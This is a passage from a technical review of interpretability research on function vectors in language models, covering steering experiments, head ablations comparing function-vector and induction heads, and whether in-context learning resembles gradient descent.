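The vector works much better when the prompt contains shuffled demonstrations than when it contains none. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer, so they may provide part of the information required for the task, while the vector provides the rest.

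This doesn't seem to be the only method of selecting heads that works. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, selected heads by how far each head's output departs from what its average attention predicts, without measuring the head's effect on the answer. The resulting vectors transferred about as well.

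Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Without the antonym vector, GPT-J almost never followed 'The word "x", means' with the antonym of x. With the vector, the antonym appeared within the next five tokens 55.2% of the time. The rate was still 52.7% when the sentence was a prompt for a synonym.

### Antonyms as an example

Todd and colleagues point out that a function vector for antonyms cannot work simply by shifting the hidden state from one word to the other, as a fixed shift might turn "France" into "Paris". If adding v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would give back the original hidden state, so 2v would be zero, and so would v.

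A fixed vector can still produce antonyms if later layers respond to it in a nonlinear way. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, a meaning m, which is 1 for "big" and −1 for "small", and a task signal t, which is normally 0. Later layers compute

output = m × (1 − 2t)

When t is 0, the model outputs the original word. Adding the vector (0, 1) sets t to 1, which turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". The vector switches on a computation that the later layers can already do, and it contains neither word.

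Real function vectors behave more like this switch than like a shift between words. They have almost no effect when added in the last layers, where little computation remains. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable from the hidden states only in layers 28 to 32.

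Todd and colleagues also tested whether the vector works just by making certain words more likely. Passing GPT-J's antonym vector through the output matrix gives words such as "lesser", "wrong" and "negate". They constructed a new vector that gave the same probabilities to the 100 most likely tokens. It reached only 4.8% zero-shot accuracy on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals, the reconstructed vector reached 58.1% and the original 83.2%. Making the names of capitals more likely evidently accounts for much of the accuracy on that task, since the query already contains the country.

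### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a vector represents a task, it might be possible to combine tasks by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and tried to build a vector for "name the capital of the last country":

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

They compared the composed vector with ten demonstrations of the full task and with the function vector extracted from such demonstrations (accuracy in per cent):

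| Task on the last item | Demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capitalised first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |

The first row is good evidence that demonstrations select an existing ability. GPT-J could name the capital of the last country at least 60% of the time, but with ten demonstrations it did so only 32% of the time, so its difficulty was in identifying the task rather than doing it. The row for plurals is evidence against this idea. Demonstrations did far better there than either vector, so prompting must provide something that the function vector lacks.

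Part of the missing information may be in other heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems in which every answer is 1 too high, so that 2 + 2 = 5. Several heads each contributed a distinct part of the "+1".

### Removing function-vector heads and induction heads

Inserting a vector can show that it is sufficient for a task, but a model with demonstrations in its prompt might reach the same answer through a different mechanism. To test whether the model needs certain attention heads, researchers remove them and measure how much its performance drops.

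The main alternative to function-vector heads as an explanation of in-context learning is induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Novak" followed "Marta" earlier, an induction head at the next "Marta" attends to "Novak" and makes the model more likely to predict it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying.

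Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt.

Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Some induction heads also had high function-vector scores, however. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

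The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because of how researchers identify them. A head gets a high function-vector score by raising the probability of right answers in few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures only attention to repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, so heads that help only on the selection tasks can't explain the result. But one would still expect heads chosen for their effect on answers to matter more than heads chosen for where they attend, so the small effect of the remaining induction heads is the more surprising result.

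The disagreement with the earlier work is partly about what counts as in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as model size increased.

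Induction heads can also be essential when the task is to continue a pattern. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance.

Copying also overlaps with doing a task. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found induction heads that copy whole words by meaning instead of copying single tokens. These heads are responsible for word-level translation, a standard task for function vectors. Without the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

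Removing a group of heads shows only the group's net effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that, in three Pythia models, some of the heads that respond to demonstration labels work against the correct answer. The damage from removing the whole group could therefore understate how much the helpful heads contribute.

The order in which these heads appear during training further complicates the account. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so its first gains probably came from a mechanism other than function vectors. Many heads started as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction, the simpler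 mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### Different vectors for the same task

If demonstrations only identify a task, an instruction that names the task should have much the same effect inside the model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by extracting function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, these vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

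But the instructions mostly relied on other heads. Only seven of the top 20 heads were the same for both kinds of prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. In some cases, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector in a similar direction.

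Davidson and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and instructions use partly overlapping mechanisms, but they can't rule out a common representation that their method misses. The heads common to both produced more similar outputs in later layers, so the two mechanisms may converge after the point where function vectors act.

Demonstrations of the same task give different function vectors when their format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared open-ended prompts with multiple-choice ones in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, such as antonyms, the function vectors from the two formats were nearly perpendicular. Within one format, vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the largest Llama model.

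Nearly perpendicular vectors can still share a small component that matters for the answer, so these cosines don't rule out task information shared across formats. A large format component can also give vectors for different tasks a high cosine. For example, if the first number of a vector represents the format and the second represents the task, an antonym vector of (3, 1) and a past-tense vector of (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8.

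The steering experiments are more convincing. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt with three antonym demonstrations, two translations into French, and then the query "salty". Without steering, the antonym "sweet" had a probability of 2%. The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised that probability by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead made the beginnings of French antonyms more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

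They also built "concept vectors" from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. These raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. In every model, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had at most four in common. Concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect zero-shot. The models therefore do represent relations in a form that is fairly independent of format, but mostly not in the heads that have the largest effect on the answer.

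Todd and colleagues found that function vectors transfer to unrelated text. Their test sentences varied widely, but all were in English and none was multiple-choice, which limits the finding. A function vector seems to represent something like "continue with the English antonym" more than the abstract idea of opposites.

### Tasks that one vector does not carry

Most of these studies use simple tasks with very short answers. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B the harder task of finding the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", for example, that part is "call customer service often".

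Vectors worked well for finding the negation word, with about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For finding the part of the sentence that this word negates, accuracy was between 0% and 50%, even though the test included only sentences that the models got right with ten demonstrations. Answer length probably doesn't fully explain the low accuracy, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word of the negated part.

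Gröger and colleagues' results suggest the same limit, because much of the gain from demonstrations depended on changes that differed across inputs.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a clearer failure by combining tasks with their inverses. In one task, the model had to change "a" to "A" but also "B" to "b". These are the accuracies for LLaMA 7B, in per cent:

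| Task | Forward only: demonstrations | Forward only: task vector | Both directions: demonstrations | Both directions: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Present to gerund | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English to Italian | 84 | 78 | 70 | 47 |

With the task vector, the model gave the right letter but chose its case almost at random. Antonyms also work in both directions, but they were an exception. The model scored 83% on them with demonstrations and 73% with the vector.

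Dong and colleagues propose that the failure occurs because a task vector acts like a single demonstration. In a linear model, one gradient step from zero on one pair gives a rank-one matrix W, whose outputs are all multiples of one vector u. If W turns x into y and y into x, both must be multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1. Such a matrix can copy or reverse a vector, but it can't swap two unrelated ones. Dong and colleagues count antonyms as reversals.

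The failure is real, but this explanation is doubtful in a language model. The layers above the inserted vector are nonlinear, so the limit on rank-one matrices may not apply to them. Antonyms also tend to have similar word vectors, not opposite ones, because they occur in similar sentences.

A simpler explanation is that the task vector contains information about the dummy query. If the right answer to the dummy query is a capital letter, the copied hidden state may represent "answer with a capital", which is right for only half of the real queries. Antonyms would avoid this problem because the same ability works in both directions. One could test this explanation by checking whether the model's wrong answers have the same case as the dummy query's answer.

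Dong and colleagues also inserted a separate vector at every arrow in prompts that contained demonstrations. With four demonstrations, LLaMA 13B's accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. If the main problem were that a vector acts as only a single demonstration, one might have expected the extra vectors to help more.

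## How demonstrations combine into a function vector, and whether gradient descent could produce it

A function vector can replace the demonstrations on many simple tasks, but this doesn't explain how the model turns several demonstrations into one vector. Recent experiments suggest that the model roughly adds up one vector per demonstration, giving more weight to the demonstrations that best identify the task. A step of gradient descent is also a sum over examples, so the function vector and gradient descent accounts could both be right.

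### How information reaches the last token

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced the flow of information in Gemma 2 2B by cutting connections between parts of the prompt. To cut a connection, they replaced the keys and values that one position supplies to another with those from a prompt of random words. In the simplest circuit they tried, each demonstration's answer could draw on its own input, and the last token could draw on the answers and the query, but the demonstrations could not draw on one another. They then restored the links between neighbouring demonstrations. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, in per cent:

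| Task | Full model | Demonstrations read separately | Neighbouring demonstrations linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Copying a word | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Athlete to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |
| Capitalising a word | 99 | 55 | 94 |

Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the model works in two stages. In the lower half of the network, information from earlier demonstrations is added to the representations of later ones. In the middle and upper layers, this information moves to the last token, mostly from the demonstrations' answers. The function-vector heads belong largely to this second stage. In the 27-billion-parameter version of the model, performance on the capitals task depended less on links between demonstrations, but without those links the model scored only 34% on the capitalisation task.

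When the last token collected information from other correct demonstrations of the same task, accuracy did not fall. When it collected information from wrong pairs, such as "France" with "London", the model failed at four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, it kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, the model apparently needs to see only that the inputs are athletes and the answers are sports, which may help explain why random labels sometimes do little harm.

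### One vector per demonstration

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a later study from the same group, examines how the last token combines what it collects. The researchers computed a function vector v for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. Then they masked attention so that the last token could attend to only one demonstration and the query, which gave a separate vector vᵢ for each demonstration. Finally, they used least squares to fit

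v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with the same weights for every prompt in a batch.

In Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine between the real and fitted vectors was at least 0.925, and the fit's mean R² (the share of variation explained) was at least 0.875. The fitted vectors also recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy when inserted into zero-shot prompts. The sum still worked reasonably well with 20 demonstrations, which the researchers tested on two tasks in two models. In those tests, the cosines were between 0.85 and 0.97, and the fitted vectors reached 82% to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy.

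Part of this result follows from how attention works, because a head's output is always a weighted sum of values. But the attention weights normally change from prompt to prompt and can also change with masking, so one set of weights might not have worked for every prompt and for 20 heads at once.

As a control, the researchers repeated the fit with single-demonstration vectors taken from the wrong prompts. The cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.80, so most of the good fit comes from what the prompts have in common, probably the task itself, and a smaller part comes from the individual demonstrations.

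### More weight for informative demonstrations

The weights depend on whether information can pass between the demonstrations. The table shows the relative sizes of the weights for the past-tense task in Gemma 2 2B. In the ambiguous prompts, only demonstrations 2 and 4 identify the task. The others use verbs such as "let", whose past tense is the same as the present, so they could also be examples of copying.

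| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, read separately | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, linked | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous, read separately | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous, linked | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the model processes ordinary demonstrations separately, the later ones count more. Links between the demonstrations largely remove this recency bias. In ambiguous prompts, the links shift weight to the informative demonstrations.

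The attention of the function-vector heads changes in a similar way. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when the demonstrations were read separately, hardly more than the 30% they would get if attention were divided equally. With the links in place, they received 61%.

Links between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing where the last token attends (routing) or what it collects there (content). To separate the two, the researchers ran each prompt with and without the links, then combined attention queries and keys from one run with values from the other. Suppose the resulting function vectors reach these accuracies:

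| | Content without links | Content with links |
|---|---|---|
| Routing without links | 40% | 45% |
| Routing with links | 60% | 70% |

Better routing adds 20 points with the old content and 25 with the new, an average of 22.5. Better content adds 5 points with the old routing and 10 with the new, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the total gain of 30 points.

The researchers did this calculation for 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt layout. Routing contributed at least 5 points in 146 of them and content did in 56, but in only three did content reach 5 points when routing did not. On ordinary prompts, neither contributed as much as 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations.

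Bakalova and colleagues had found signs of the same process in Gemma 2 2B. When seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous, the full model got 95% of the past tenses right, but 56% when it processed each demonstration separately. In a circuit that reached 90%, they replaced the information the last token received from the unambiguous demonstrations with the corresponding information from prompts that had no ambiguous ones. Accuracy fell to 46%, even though the replacements came from good examples of the task. The representations of the unambiguous demonstrations evidently have to include information about the ambiguous ones to outweigh them.

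### Why a sum does not settle the matter

In full-batch gradient descent, the first step is exactly a sum of one contribution per example. With the one-weight model and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on (1, 2) alone moves the weight from 0 to 0.2, and one step on (2, 4) alone moves it from 0 to 0.8. One step on both examples together moves it to 0.5, the average of the two results.

The sum remains a good approximation after a second step. Two steps on each example alone give 0.38 and 1.28, which average 0.83, while two steps on both together give 0.875. An approximate sum is therefore compatible with several steps of gradient descent, and equally compatible with a model that combines evidence from the examples about which familiar task to do.

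Other properties could separate the two accounts:

| Property | Gradient descent on a small internal model | A fixed vector that selects a task |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on different queries | A learned matrix multiplies the query, so the effect varies | The model adds the same vector for every query |
| Weight of a demonstration | Depends on the error in predicting its answer | Depends on how clearly it identifies the task |
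| Effect of the other demonstrations | None in the first full-batch step, but possible in later or sequential steps | Possible, for example through attention |
| Change across layers | Repeated steps reduce the error | One round of collecting information may be enough |

The distinction is less strict than it appears in the table, because the function vector could contain the weights of a small model, which later layers could apply to the query.

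### A vector or a matrix

In the toy constructions, a demonstration counts more when its input is similar to the query. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by taking the keys or attention queries that the last token uses to collect information and replacing them with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. On capitals, for example, it was 80% before and 81% after either replacement. Therefore, either the model selects demonstrations without comparing them to the query, or the selection hardly affects accuracy on these tasks.

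This may not hold for all tasks. Bakalova and colleagues note that earlier work on text classification found that demonstrations similar to the query had more influence, though that work relied mostly on comparing representations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also reports that on ambiguous capitalisation prompts, the query strongly affected which demonstrations received attention.

The function vector accounts for only part of what demonstrations do. Gröger and colleagues traced much of the gain to input-specific changes, which gradient descent would produce, but so would many other mechanisms. If the changes came from gradient descent on a linear model, they should be a linear function of the query's representation, with a rank no higher than the number of demonstrations, because the weight update is a sum of one outer product per demonstration. No one appears to have tested this in a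 language model.

### Theories that derive task vectors

Dong and colleagues have the most complete theory that combines task vectors with gradient descent. They analyse linear attention trained on regression, where each demonstration in the prompt consists of an input, an arrow and an answer. Under some restrictions on the weights, they find solutions in which the first layer joins each input to its answer and writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at each arrow. Later layers perform gradient descent with the curvature correction that von Oswald and colleagues found. The arrow's hidden state is the task vector, and it acts as one blended demonstration when inserted into another prompt.

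Blending demonstrations loses information about which answer belongs to which input. Suppose one demonstration pairs the input (1, 0) with the answer 2, and another pairs (0, 1) with −1. One gradient step from zero, with a learning rate of 1 on the summed loss, gives the matrix (2, −1). Adding the demonstrations together first gives the input (1, 1) and the answer 1, and a step on that pair gives the matrix (1, 1). For the query (0, 1), this second matrix gives 1 instead of −1.

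In Dong and colleagues' regression models, an inserted vector performed about as well as one demonstration, as the theory predicts. In LLaMA 13B, the vector usually did better, scoring 85.2% against 56.2% for one demonstration on linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, and 73.5% against 57.8% on translation. The close match in the regression models was therefore not reproduced in LLaMA 13B, but this doesn't refute the theory, because a blend of ten demonstrations could be more useful than a typical single one.

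Their theory also gives the task vector a minor role. The toy models predict just as well without arrows in the prompt, because they can run gradient descent on the demonstrations directly. The vector becomes useful as a backup copy when training randomly drops tokens. But in language models, removing function-vector heads considerably lowers accuracy even with all the demonstrations in the prompt.

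*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that small transformers trained from scratch on tasks such as linear regression can form task vectors. The vectors were noisy, and the researchers had to add a special training loss to make them strong and confine them to one place in the network. So task vectors can appear on problems where toy models also learn gradient descent, but this doesn't show that the learned gradient descent produces them.

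Other theories derive task vectors without implicit gradient descent. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), gradient descent trains the transformer, but the trained model answers by retrieving a task vector and adding it to the query's vector. The theory covers factual recall with one-token answers.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* contains a theorem about a model with one softmax attention layer that must distinguish two tasks. In the solution that minimizes the study's loss, every unambiguous demonstration of a task produces the same vector, and the model gives no attention to ambiguous ones if an unambiguous one is present. Attention in Gemma shifts in a similar way, although ambiguous demonstrations still received 39% of it. The theorem shows that a model can attend to informative demonstrations without implicit gradient descent, but not that training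 would find this solution.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studies how such an ability might arise. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on artificial encyclopedia entries about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. The models learned the facts but almost always failed when a prompt gave only pairs of subjects and attributes, like "Colosseum, Italy". Fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects taught the models to answer for the other half too, and vectors that represented the type of attribute appeared in their hidden states. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that the models learned a new way to access facts they already had. This fits the idea that demonstrations select a task, but is little evidence about tasks that a model hasn't learned in advance.

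### Surprising demonstrations

If demonstrations act through prediction errors, surprising ones should have more influence. The best evidence comes from structural priming, the tendency to repeat a sentence structure one has just encountered. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child", and most verbs occur more often with one structure than the other. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that a structure influences language models more when it is unusual for the verb, as is also true of people.

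*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) tested whether vectors similar to task vectors reproduce this effect. They averaged hidden states from Llama models after sentences with a given verb and structure, then added the average to the hidden states of new sentences. From layer 15 of Llama 2 13B onwards, the vectors made the model favour the structure they came from. But a vector from sentences with "to" raised the preference for "to" more when the verb usually takes it, which is the opposite of what learning from errors predicts.

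Zhou and colleagues could read an error signal from the vectors, and editing that signal shifted the model's preferences as a gradient update would. But the unedited vectors did not reproduce the larger shift that follows a surprising example, so something else in the full prompt must cause it, at least in this kind of task. Even that larger shift would not prove gradient descent, because a Bayesian learner also changes its beliefs more after an unexpected observation.

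The results on ambiguous prompts fit both readings. If a model predicts copying, its error is small on "let → let" and large on "make → made", so learning from errors would also give the second demonstration more weight. But in the toy constructions the error is part of the attention values, whereas in the language models most of the improvement came from routing. This difference counts against those constructions more than against learning from errors in general.

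A better test would use demonstrations that are surprising but uninformative about the task. Some of the study's prompts translate English words into Japanese, and some of the answers would also be correct in Chinese. Among words with the same translation in both languages, an obscure one should get more weight than a common one if weight depends on the model's prediction error, but not if it depends only on how strongly the demonstration indicates the target language.

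### Influence between demonstrations

One full-batch gradient step on fixed representations can't explain why the model gives the same demonstration more weight when the others are ambiguous. The step computes each demonstration's error from the same starting weights, so the other demonstrations don't affect that error. Sequential descent could explain this, because several demonstrations that look like copying would move the weights toward copying and increase the error on an unambiguous one such as "make → made". Repeated full-batch steps also let the demonstrations affect one another.

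Bakalova and colleagues found that links between demonstrations also help on regression. They trained transformers with 4 to 12 layers on linear functions of 20 variables, with and without such links. The shallower models did much worse without them, but allowing links between the answers closed nearly all of the gap. Repeated gradient steps should produce this pattern, since the toy construction stores each example's remaining error with its answer and updates it from all the examples.

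In Gemma, though, the links between answers seem to carry simpler information. On the capitals task with ten demonstrations, replacing this information with that from mismatched countries and capitals caused no significant loss, as long as the answers were still capitals. A gradient step on a mismatched pair such as "France → London" would have taught the model something wrong. Correct pairs mattered somewhat for capitalisation with three demonstrations, so the links may carry more information on some tasks.

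### Repeated steps

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, tried to improve task vectors by treating them as weights trained by gradient descent. Their "state vector" consists of the attention outputs at an arrow token in the lower layers. They took one such vector after each demonstration and treated the difference between successive vectors as a gradient step. They then averaged the last seven vectors and added a momentum term computed from the differences. These are average accuracies on six tasks, in per cent:

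| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector, no demonstrations in the prompt | 53.7 | 35.6 |
| Averaged state vector | 63.9 | 41.5 |
| Averaged state vector with momentum | 65.2 | 43.9 |
| Ten demonstrations in the prompt | 72.5 | 55.8 |

Most of the improvement came from averaging, which would reduce noise whether or not the vectors came from gradient descent, and the small gain from momentum is only weak evidence for the gradient descent account. When Li and colleagues replaced momentum with the optimisers Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam, average accuracy fell to 11.7%, 0.8% and 6.7%. They describe this as a discrepancy between state vectors and weights trained by gradient descent. But these optimisers rescale each coordinate separately, which can badly distort a vector's direction, and Li and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good settings, so the drop in accuracy is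 weak evidence against the account.

State vectors in Llama 2 7B worked better as they included more layers, up to the 14th, and then got worse. Repeated gradient steps could produce this pattern, but so could heads in different layers that each add a different piece of information about the task. To distinguish these explanations, one could insert vectors from successive layers into zero-shot prompts and measure the model's error on the original demonstrations. If the layers perform gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model, with small enough steps, the error should fall from layer to layer and each step should shrink as the error does. This prediction has not been tested in pretrained language models.
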